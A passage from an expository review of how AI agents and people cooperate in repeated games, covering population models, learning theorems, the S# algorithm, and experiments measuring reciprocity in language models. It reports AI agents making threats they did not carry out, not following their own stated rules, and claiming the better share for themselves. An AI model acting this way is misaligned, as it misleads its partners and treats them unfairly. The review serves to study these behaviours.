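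The correction does not change the ranking, and discriminating proposers still need far fewer agents than strict receivers do. But discriminating proposers are more sensitive to the payoffs. Across a range of offers, agent numbers and selection intensities, they led to nearly complete fairness in about half of the cases. Strict receivers and generous proposers together did so in about 88%, although those cases included up to 200 AI agents instead of up to 100.

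Enforcement also wastes payoffs while it is still changing people's behaviour. With 76 strict AI receivers, 100 lenient human receivers and only stingy proposers, receivers refuse 43% of offers, and each refusal wastes the whole sum. A discriminating proposer wastes nothing, because every receiver accepts its offer. The cost of building and running such agents could also reduce total welfare even as fairness increases, according to the study.

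### AI agents that would learn

The obvious objection to all these models is that their AI agents don't learn, when learning is what raises the question about large AI systems. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) accept that programmed agents are far simpler than current autonomous systems. They argue that simple agents make population-wide effects mathematically tractable, and they cite experiments in which very simple bots improved coordination or sustained cooperation among people. Hintze and Adami propose that later models replace imposed behaviour with reinforcement learning, so that agents could learn to treat people as people treat them.

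*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* separates the problem of how cooperation emerges among selfish agents from that of designing an agent that can cooperate with others unlike itself. For the first problem, it argues that a mechanism that aligns individual and group payoffs should work regardless of how the agents learn.

This reply applies better to the humans in these models than to the AI agents. If 30% of the population is Discriminatory, b = 4 and c = 1, any selfish person does better by cooperating, whether they copy others, follow a gradient or calculate their best action. But a Discriminatory agent gets b − c with a human cooperator and would get b by defecting, so an agent that learned from its own payoffs in the one-shot game would stop cooperating.

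Owners would face the same temptation to defect. Suppose 40 Discriminatory agents serve 40 different owners in a population with 100 humans. The humans still do better by cooperating if four of the agents start defecting, but not if five do. Each owner can save c per cooperator by having their agent defect, and leave the others to maintain the incentive. Assuming that the agents follow a fixed rule hides this second social dilemma. The result holds only if someone enforces the rule on the owners.

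Han and colleagues list shared ownership among the features that current models leave out. Most models treat artificial agents as independent, although many may belong to one company or act for the same interest group. A single owner of all 40 agents would have a reason to keep most of them cooperative, so the free-riding among owners would not arise. But the owner could also change all of them in one update, and might make them favour its own customers whether or not those customers cooperate, as Edison's cars might. If 30% of the population is AI and a third of those agents do this, the agents that still respond to cooperation make up only 20% of the population. That is below the required quarter, so defecting is again the better choice.

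They also point out that humans and AI agents vary. People in different societies regard machines differently, and agents differ in appearance, communication and ability. Some of this variation is easy to model, such as differences in accuracy among Discriminatory agents. In that case, α times their average degree of reciprocity must exceed c/b, so a larger number of less accurate agents can replace a smaller number of more accurate ones. Variation among humans is harder to include because the model gives every human the same β and the same willingness to copy an AI.

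People's expectations of AI may also change, partly because laws and norms change with the technology. Han and colleagues give the example of transparency requirements. If a law makes agents identify themselves and people then stop copying them, Samaritans lose their effect in the donation game. The payoff threshold for Discriminatory agents stays the same, as long as people notice what their own behaviour earns them. Laboratory evidence gives some reason to expect such differences. Participants in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with humans, but less with agents designed to be cooperative.

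## Learning to cooperate with an existing population

Programmed agents can push people towards cooperation, but people often already have ways of cooperating. An AI agent that joins them has to learn those ways, and it can fail even if it cooperates well with agents like itself.

### Two conventions

In the earlier example of two delivery robots at a narrow doorway, a robot earns 1 if it goes while the other waits, and each loses 10 if they collide. In one town, the robot from the north goes first on odd days and the robot from the south goes first on even days. In a second town, the days are swapped. Under both conventions, each robot earns an average of 0.5 per day.

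If a northern robot moves from the first town to the second, it collides with the local robot on odd days and both wait on even days, so each averages −5. If both robots learn by adopting the other's convention after every collision, they collide every day and average −10.

A newcomer could wait on the first day and watch what the local robot does. It would miss at most one passage, and this approach works as long as the local robot sticks to its convention. Waiting fails with a partner that treats one wrong move as the sign of a stranger and never coordinates again. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy. A guarantee therefore needs narrower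 assumptions about the partner.

### Consistent and compatible partners

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, let the AI study records of a population's members playing each other before it plays one of them. The game has two players, N actions for each, T rounds, and payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player has a private type that determines its payoffs. The members meet two conditions:

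- Consistency: against any partner at all, a member's regret per round is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Compatibility: when two members play each other, then with probability at least 1 − δ both earn, to within ε per round, what some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the single round would pay them.

An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal in this sense if no other equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. Loftin and colleagues construct a population that meets both conditions. Its members use the first k rounds for a handshake, a sequence of moves that signals their types, and then play an equilibrium the population has agreed on for those types. If a partner gets the handshake wrong, or a member's regret grows too large, the member switches to multiplicative weights.

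The AI's task is to keep its altruistic regret low:

altruistic regret = Σ (v − u_t).

Here u_t is the partner's payoff in round t, and v is its payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for it. The AI's own payoff does not appear.

This standard is low. In the doorway game, the partner's worst equilibrium is the one in which the AI always goes, so an AI that goes every day adds no altruistic regret once its partner has learned to wait. In the donation game, v is the payoff from mutual defection, so an AI can meet the standard by always defecting. Low-regret members of the population also hardly ever cooperate in that game. The theory addresses the choice between conventions but does not solve social dilemmas.

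### How many records the AI needs

Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. If members are consistent but not compatible, their records may contain only poor outcomes, because low-regret learners can settle at any coarse correlated equilibrium. Even unlimited records then cannot guarantee low altruistic regret. If members are compatible but not consistent, they may punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, so the AI has to copy a member without error.

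With both conditions, the AI still has to get through the handshake. Two players can produce N^(2k) different histories in k rounds, and an AI that meets a history missing from its records can only guess. If its records contain M of them, it fails with probability

(1 − 1/N^k) × (1 − M/N^(2k)).

With two actions and a five-round handshake, there are 1,024 histories, and the AI must have seen 919 of them to keep the risk below 10%. With ten rounds, it must have seen about 944,000. The requirement grows as N^(2k), as the theorem states and the algebra confirms, although one line of the proof gives N^(3k). After a failed handshake, the altruistic regret can reach its maximum of 1 per round.

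Plain imitation would mean copying a member for the whole game. Since a member's next move can depend on everything that has happened so far, the number of situations to learn grows exponentially with the length of the game. The main theorem of Loftin and colleagues shows that the AI needs to imitate only for the first h rounds. Its expected altruistic regret per round is then at most

2δ + E + (2(T − h)/T + 1)ε, where E = N^(2(h+1)) · m · h² · ln K / K.

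K is the number of recorded games, m is the number of types, and E limits the harm from imperfect imitation. With two actions and two types, these numbers of records bring E down to 0.1:

| Rounds to imitate | Recorded games |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36 million |
| 10 | 220 billion |
| 100 | About 10⁶⁸ |

These numbers of records are sufficient, but a good learner may need far fewer. The saving depends on the population coordinating quickly, because the theorem also requires members to be compatible within the first h rounds. If members begin with a long handshake that has poor payoffs, the AI must imitate them for longer, and each extra round multiplies the sufficient number of records by more than four.

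### Imitate, then commit

The proof describes a strategy for the AI:

1. The AI copies the population for h rounds. With enough records, these rounds look much like an opening between two members, so by compatibility the partner is earning about as much as in some good equilibrium.
2. The AI counts how often each pair of moves occurred. It picks one of the partner's moves at random, in proportion to its frequency, and finds the mixture of its own moves that accompanied it.
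3. It plays that mixture for the rest of the game.
4. The partner has low regret against anyone, so it earns nearly as much as its best reply to the mixture would. That reply pays at least as much as the move picked in step 2. Averaged over the random pick, the partner does about as well as it did in the opening.

The AI never has to learn how members behave late in the game, because the partner's own interest takes over from the convention.

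A drawback of step 2 is that it can end a fair arrangement. Suppose the AI and a local robot take turns using the doorway during the opening. The AI goes half the time and waits half the time, so step 2 commits it with equal probability to always going or always waiting. The partner still expects 0.5 per day, but instead of sharing the doorway, one robot chosen at random now gets it permanently.

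### Do people meet the conditions?

People fail the consistency condition whenever they sustain cooperation in a social dilemma, because each cooperative move adds to their regret. People who hold grudges can also fail it, if they keep punishing when another move would give them a higher payoff. Traffic is a more promising case, because a driver only has to do about as well as they would have on the best single route to have low regret.

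The guarantee is also weak for short relationships. With δ = 0.01 and five rounds of imitation, the standard bounds for multiplicative weights give an ε of about 0.02 over 10,000 rounds and 0.21 over 100. If E is 0.1, the theorem limits the partner's loss to 0.18 per round in the long game and 0.73 in the short one. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.73 rules out very little, and few people deal with the same partner 10,000 times.

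The records must also include each player's type, meaning what that person wanted, and ordinary records of behaviour don't contain this. Experiments with a different kind of algorithm suggest that whether people are compatible with one another depends on whether they can talk.

### S++: arriving with many strategies

An agent can bring a range of strategies and quickly find out which one works, instead of studying one population beforehand. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) judges such agents by their "disappointment", which is policy regret except that the alternatives can be whole strategies or even learning algorithms. No algorithm can eliminate disappointment against every partner, so Crandall aims to keep it low against many likely ones.

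S++ was the algorithm that came out of this work, and Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested it with people. It first computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the payoffs. The version that met people had thirteen. Five offer a particular compromise and keep to it, and five offer the same compromises but punish a partner who deviates. The others include a strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff and a simple learning algorithm. S++ then repeats four steps:

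1. Estimate the highest payoff that each expert could achieve.
2. Set aside the experts whose potential is below the current aspiration level.
3. Choose one of the rest by a "satisficing" rule, which looks for a good enough payoff instead of the best one, and follow it for m rounds.
4. Replace the aspiration level α by λ^m · α + (1 − λ^m) · R, where R is the average payoff over those rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

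In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose α starts at 4 and λ^m = 0.9. Mutual cooperation yields only 3, so S++ begins with experts that try to get more. If the partner resists and R is 1 each time, α falls to 3.7 after the first attempt and below 3 after the fourth. S++ can then consider mutual cooperation.

The punishing experts provably make accepting their offer the partner's best reply, because they punish until the partner has earned less since its deviation than it would have earned by accepting. A partner who defects once against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. One round of punishment brings its total to 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation, so the punishment lasts two rounds. But this guarantee assumes that S++ keeps following the same expert, and S++ may switch.

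The evidence for S++ as a whole comes from tournaments. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in two-player, two-action games lasting 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, using six measures of success. S++ ranked first or second on every measure at every game length. Generous tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not across the full set of games. Algorithms designed for low regret did poorly, including Exp3, which had an average rank of 17.

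Copies of S++ also cooperated with each other, but S++ and people reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds across four games. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

### Adding talk

Crandall and colleagues then gave S++ the ability to exchange messages and called the result S#. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Because each expert represents a recognisable plan, S# can announce that plan. It proposes an outcome, threatens to punish deviations, praises a partner who complies and says when it has forgiven a partner who deviated. When the partner proposes a plan that could meet S#'s aspiration level, S# considers only the experts that fit the plan. It gives less weight to proposals from partners who break their own, and it may stop sending messages to partners who keep ignoring its proposals.

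Three studies involved 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a turn-taking game and a prisoner's dilemma through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, although it sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

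Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than human pairs or mixed pairs did. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two human habits. Many participants abandoned cooperation after it was established, and a sizeable share broke their promises. Without these habits, they estimate, human pairs would have done nearly as well as S# pairs. The experiments predate today's language models, and players chose their messages from a fixed list, so the results show the value of clear proposals more than that of free conversation.

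### A clash of conventions in the laboratory

Later work with S# found a real case of two conventions that fail when each player follows a different one. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), two players take turns picking coloured blocks and earn money for valid sets. They can settle for a modest but safe split in every round, or they can take turns getting the best set from one round to the next. Alternating pays both players more, but the one who gives way first has to trust the other.

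| Pair | With communication | Without communication |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Mostly alternate | Mostly choose the safe split |
| Two copies of S# | Mostly alternate | Mostly alternate |
| A person and S# | Mostly alternate | Mostly fight |

None of the ten human pairs who could not communicate alternated. They averaged $0.67 per player per round, compared with $1.08 for pairs who could talk. When people played an S#-controlled robot that gave no signals, the two cooperated in about a quarter of rounds. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot explained its strategy or showed emotions.

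The aspiration level explains much of the clash. It starts high, so S# passes over the safe split and either tries to alternate or insists on the best set for itself. By the time its aspirations have fallen, the two players may already be in conflict. The high starting level also affects fairness. In 12 of the 22 pairs where the robot announced its strategy, it proposed that it should always get the best set, while people made that demand in only 4. Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 per round and its human partners earned $0.61.

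To check whether people were simply reacting to a robot, Whiting and colleagues had a human assistant secretly play the moves that S# chose. The ten participants fought with this partner about as much as others had with the silent robot, which suggests that the strategy was the main cause of the fighting. However, the sample was small, and the difference in overall cooperation between these pairs and human pairs was only marginally significant.

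### Partners the agent has never met

A guarantee is easier to obtain if everyone already agrees on what cooperation looks like. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) extend tit-for-tat to games with long sequences of moves. Their agent learns a cooperative policy and a safe one. Whenever its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy, the agent plays the safe policy long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained. A fully informed partner then does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided the partner's loss from permanent non-cooperation exceeds 1/δ times its largest possible gain from one deviation, where δ is the weight on the future.

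In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the loss is 20 and the threshold is about 1.1, so the condition holds easily. But the theorem assumes that all fully cooperative policies are compatible and divide the payoffs in the same way. The two towns violate that assumption. Lerer and Peysakhovich say that choosing among conventions is a separate problem, which often depends on context.

Research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent works with teammates it has never met, addresses unfamiliar conventions more directly. It usually assumes that the whole team shares one reward, which removes the dilemma. *ROTATE* (2025) trains an agent with teammates that expose its largest shortfall relative to each teammate's best possible partner. In practice, the method aims only to make that shortfall small, although ideally the agent would have none with any teammate.

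*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) deals with partners who change during a game. Its agent minimises tracking regret, which compares the agent's performance with that of the best sequence of choices instead of the best single choice. When the researchers replaced tracking regret with ordinary regret, the agent failed to adjust to a new partner and earned less in the second half of the game.

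## How people and language models play in experiments

The guarantees described so far depend on how the players behave. Theorems about a fixed strategy assume that the agent keeps to one rule, while theorems about learners and imitators assume that players move towards strategies with higher payoffs. Samaritan agents spread cooperation in the donation game only if people copy them, and population models usually assume that people respond to a machine's moves as they would to the same moves from a human. Experiments have tested all of these assumptions to some degree, but copying hardly at all.

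### People who know their partner is a machine

How people treat a machine depends partly on whether they believe it is one. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. According to the summary in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but the advantage disappeared once people learned that they were playing a bot.

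In a related experiment by Jurgis Karpus, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, reported by The Next Web (2021), people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans but exploited the agents more. Low expectations of the machine can't explain this difference. Payoff-seeking can't either, because defection earns more against both kinds of partner in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some cooperation between people must therefore come from concern for the partner. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, calls the lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty" and notes that people also feel less guilt about exploiting machines.

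Later experiments only partly agree. In one, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. If people cooperated 15 percentage points less often with an AI than with a human, the AI would earn 0.45 less per round on average in a donation game with b = 3.

A partner's identity may affect cooperation less in groups than in pairs. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) studied groups in which people believed that one member was an AI, and concluded that cooperation depended on the members' behaviour, not their identity. In *Experimental Exploration* (2025), the label on a partner changed cooperation in repeated two-player games, but the study had only 30 participants.

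### Talking with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Playing Against the Machine*. Each of 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with the language model GPT-5.2 or with other people, and knew which kind of partner they had. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 points and the other earned none.

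| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating, so most of the difference between its three rows comes from the people. A single chat raised the participants' own cooperation rate from 49% to 84%. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but this gap was marginally significant and faded in the last three games. The machine penalty seems to disappear when people can talk to the machine, much as S# cooperated better with people once it could send messages.

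The experiment cannot show whether there was a penalty without chat, because no human pairs played without it. Differences in location and chat time also complicate the comparison. The no-chat and human-partner groups played at Birmingham and the others at Lancaster, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model before each round but only 40 seconds with each other.

The chat records bear on strategies that rely on punishment. Players who stated a conditional rule for cooperating followed it in 94% to 98% of the cases where it applied, but carried out threats to punish in only half of 108 cases. People wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages that contained threats in this condition, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must involve threats by GPT-5.2, although Anwar and Georgalos, who report these counts, describe the empty threats as the participants'. The model did not always follow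 the rule it stated, so a partner could not rely on its messages to learn its strategy.

### How far people follow payoffs

Without chat, GPT-5.2 played something very close to tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points per game and someone who always defects can expect 105, a difference worth £3.60 at the experiment's exchange rate. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people followed a strategy of always defecting.

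These people had to discover how the model played. Mutual cooperation without chat rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that they did. This rise fits a learner that moves gradually towards higher payoffs better than one that finds the best response at once.

Incentives mattered in other experiments too. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and 29% with changing ones, as expected if they care about future rounds. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted human play better when the algorithm maximised profit than when it mimicked people.

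In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learners with people. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, both cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue or when the payoff from cooperating was higher, but the algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was risky. The algorithms sustained cooperation partly through win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that is robust in Barfuss and Meylahn's theory.

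Players can follow their incentives over a whole game and still have high regret. In Anwar and Georgalos's game, each round of mutual cooperation adds 7 points to a player's regret, because the player earns 30 points and would have earned 37 by defecting in that round. People who chatted with the model were in mutual cooperation in more than 80% of rounds, so their regret averaged at least 5.7 points per round, or 0.15 with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. They earned more than defectors would have, but the theorems about low-regret partners don't apply to them.

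### Which strategies people use

The results on selfish learners depend on how strongly partners reciprocate, which a cooperation rate doesn't show. Anwar and Georgalos therefore estimated what share of people followed each of six rules. The method assumes that everyone follows one rule but departs from it by mistake with probability γ. If a person's moves match a rule in m of n rounds, their likelihood under that rule is

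(1 − γ)^m · γ^(n − m).

The method then finds the shares and the value of γ that make everyone's moves most likely. Suppose γ is 0.1 and a person's 30 moves match always-defect 27 times and tit-for-tat 24 times. The moves are 9³, or 729, times as likely under always-defect as under tit-for-tat.

| Rule | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
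|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Under the same chat rules, people seem to reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the model. If so, they treat the two differently, even though they cooperate at similar rates. But always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all produce the same moves until somebody defects. With chat every round, only 16% of rounds with the model came after a defection and could help to distinguish these strategies. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear, but the difference in unconditional cooperation isn't (p = 0.06).

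These shares are the kind of input a theorem needs, because they determine what a partner gains by cooperating. The next table uses them to calculate a partner's expected points per game, ignoring mistakes:

| People's strategies in | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 117 | 90 | 103 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 148 | 146 | 121 |
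| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 145 | 142 | 148 |
| Person, chat every round | 146 | 142 | 119 |

In the third row, always defecting earns slightly more than reciprocating. The difference is too small to be reliable, because the 40% estimate for unconditional cooperators has a standard error of 12 points. Still, people who treat an AI this way would give it little reason to keep cooperating if its developer retrained it on its earnings. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners respond the same way to unconditional cooperators. People would probably change their strategies once the model began to defect, but these shares don't show how quickly.

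### AI in the background

People also respond to the possibility that others are using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube ran a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens, and each token put into the common pool paid 0.4 to every member. In the main comparison, 161 participants were not allowed to use AI. Half were told that the same ban applied to everyone in their group, and the other half were told that some members might be using AI.

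Contributions averaged 9.5 tokens in the first group and 7.4 in the second, a fall of 22%. The paper reports about 29% because it divides by the lower figure. The evidence is modest (p = 0.04, one-sided test). Participants also stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About the same share of people in both groups gave more when others gave more, but their contributions rose less steeply when others might be using AI. This slope is the public-goods counterpart of the degree of reciprocity. The mere possibility of AI use can therefore weaken reciprocity between people, an effect missing from population models that leave people's rules unchanged when AI arrives.

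Atella-Suri and Kube also asked two chatbots for advice 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 runs and all 20 tokens in 54. It is therefore hard to predict someone's choice from knowing only that they use "AI".

Machines can also change how people deal with one another without earning their trust. Shirado and Christakis (2017) put bots into a coordination game on a network. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, bots in central positions that behaved with moderate randomness improved coordination across the whole network. They also describe a later team-production experiment in which automated co-workers reduced performance, trust and effort, even though the machines outperformed human workers. The tasks differ, so the second experiment is not a direct replication of the first, but together they show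 that adding machines does not reliably help.

None of these experiments measures how often people copy an AI's strategy, though the strategy estimates offer one weak clue. With chat every round, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat and often described that rule, yet the estimated share of people who used tit-for-tat was zero. But these people had no reason to copy their partner and could not compare the partner's earnings with those of other players. Mimicry, the policy that worked best in Hintze and Adami's model, has also not yet been tested in human–AI groups.

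### Reciprocity in language models

Language models are easier to measure than people because a researcher can run the same game thousands of times. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Most of the social dilemmas lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

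Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. If a model kept to those two rates, they would be the p and q of a reactive strategy. The last column below shows what a partner would then gain per round by always cooperating instead of always defecting in a long donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Model | p | q | Degree of reciprocity | Partner's gain from cooperating |
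|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.77 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.97 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.22 | −0.08 | −1.24 |

The first four models would give a selfish learner a reason to cooperate, and the last three a reason to defect. None of them has p = 1, which a partner strategy requires. Falling short of 1 matters most when two similar models play each other. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 opened with cooperation and kept to these rates, they would cooperate in 59% of moves by the tenth round and 38% in the long run, because each defection makes further defections more likely.

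Affonso's figures are also limited because the nine frontier models played only fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and faced each one only once in each game. The 16 smaller models also played one another, so part of the spread in cooperation rates may come from the different opponents.

The estimates of p and q can also mislead because they ignore the model's own previous move. Suppose a model repeats its last move 95% of the time and ignores its partner. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's last move copies the model's move from two rounds ago, so it usually matches the model's current move. The model then cooperates 90.5% of the time after its partner cooperates and 9.5% of the time after its partner defects, which gives a measured degree of reciprocity of 0.81 when the true value is zero.

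This is a realistic concern. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimated all four probabilities of a memory-one strategy for five models. Write p with two letters, the first for the model's own last move and the second for its partner's. The two effects are then

- reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC)/2 − (p_CD + p_DD)/2
- persistence = (p_CC + p_CD)/2 − (p_DC + p_DD)/2.

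Persistence was slightly larger than reciprocity for Claude and much larger for the other models. Reciprocity was negative for Qwen and positive for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Persistence does not rule out a good incentive. If the two effects add up, each unit of extra cooperation by a partner raises the model's long-run cooperation by reciprocity/(1 − persistence). With a reciprocity of 0.2 and a persistence of 0.5, this is 0.4, enough to pass the threshold of one third in a long game. A short game may end before the effect has built up.

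### Round, wording and version

Using a fixed p and q also assumes that a model plays the same way throughout a game, but several models change in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds. People typically cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time, according to Affonso. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that strategies produced under selfish instructions also almost always defected in the final round.

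*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports behavior that looks like payoff-seeking. It tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas, including a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. All six defected throughout, whether or not they were reasoning models, and they mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. They cooperated far more when they could sign contracts about payments or hand their decisions to a mediator. Repeating the game also increased cooperation, but much less when partners varied.

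Claude cooperated in the last round of a repeated game, while the models in *CoopEval* all defected in a one-shot game. These results seem to conflict, because the two situations offer the same incentives. The difference may come from the history of mutual cooperation before the last round, or from the prompt, since *CoopEval* instructed its models to pursue selfish goals.

Instructions have large effects elsewhere too. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked four models to produce aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Two cooperative strategies from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other every time, while two aggressive ones did so 0.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time, so the effect of the same instruction varied by model.

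Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can affect how a model plays. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They presented these instructions as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. The format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but shifted another frontier model's by one point. GPT-5.2 also played very cooperatively with people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, so that result may depend on the prompt they used.

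Extended thinking made little difference to cooperation in the two models for which Affonso's data allow a comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with extended thinking and about 40% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended thinking and 28.5% without it.

Cooperation rates changed more between model versions. They rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini. The later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, though it is a larger model. A company that updates its agent may therefore unintentionally replace one that reciprocates with one that defects.

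Many models also fail to respond to the structure of the game, so they don't behave like selfish learners, even when they cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated half as often with changing partners as with fixed ones, but Qwen cooperated in every round with both. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with fixed ones (28%). In an earlier version of the study by Kasberger and colleagues, two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates regardless of how likely the game was to continue or the payoff from cooperation.

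### From a cooperation rate to the inputs of a theorem

A cooperation rate describes how two players behaved together, while a guarantee depends on how one of them would respond to moves that may never have occurred. Suppose one model cooperates half the time whatever its partner does, and another plays tit-for-tat with a partner who cooperates half the time. Both have a cooperation rate of 50%, but a selfish learner would learn to defect against the first and cooperate with the second.

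Testing covers only the partners and prompts researchers tried. If a model cooperates in 30 runs out of 30, its true rate of defection under those conditions could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a defection. Testing a model against tit-for-tat, however many times, doesn't show how it would treat a partner who extorts it or gets a handshake wrong.

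To estimate p and q properly, researchers can choose the partner's last move at random and vary the model's own last move separately. About 200 trials after each kind of partner move are enough to estimate reciprocity to within 0.1. Researchers would then have to repeat the test across different rounds, stakes and wordings, and use the lowest result. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Claude Opus 4.6's measured reciprocity exceeds the threshold by 0.55, but a wording effect as large as the one in GPT-5.2 could remove that margin.

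Imitation models of people require estimates of the intensity of selection β, which is how strongly payoff differences affect whom people copy, and of the chance that a person copies a machine. An experiment could estimate both by showing participants the moves and earnings of human and AI role models, then letting them switch strategies. If the payoffs differ by 1, people should copy the more successful role model 52% of the time at β = 0.1 and 73% at β = 1. About 100 choices would distinguish these two values of β. In Booker and colleagues' model, the value of β can determine whether Samaritans or Discriminatory agents work better. Han and colleagues describe the link between short experiments and long-run population models as an open question.

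To measure policy regret, researchers need to know how partners would have reacted to other moves. In an experiment, they can find out by using programmed partners.

All these inputs have to stay valid while the theorem is in use. A developer can help by freezing an agent's weights and instructions, as Anwar and Georgalos did by using one dated version of GPT-5.2 throughout. People's behavior can't be fixed this way, and their cooperation changed within seven games. A theorem about a mixed population would therefore need the share of people now using each strategy and a measured rule for how people change strategies.

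## What a cooperative outcome shows about alignment

Suppose a theorem or an experiment establishes that an AI agent ends up cooperating. Concluding that the agent is aligned takes four premises:

1. The payoffs in the game represent what people value.
2. Everyone whom the outcome affects is a player.
3. The agent pursues the payoff that the model assigns to it.
4. The outcome is desirable.

Cooperation alone establishes none of these, and each can be false while the theorem stays true.

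### Payoffs and values

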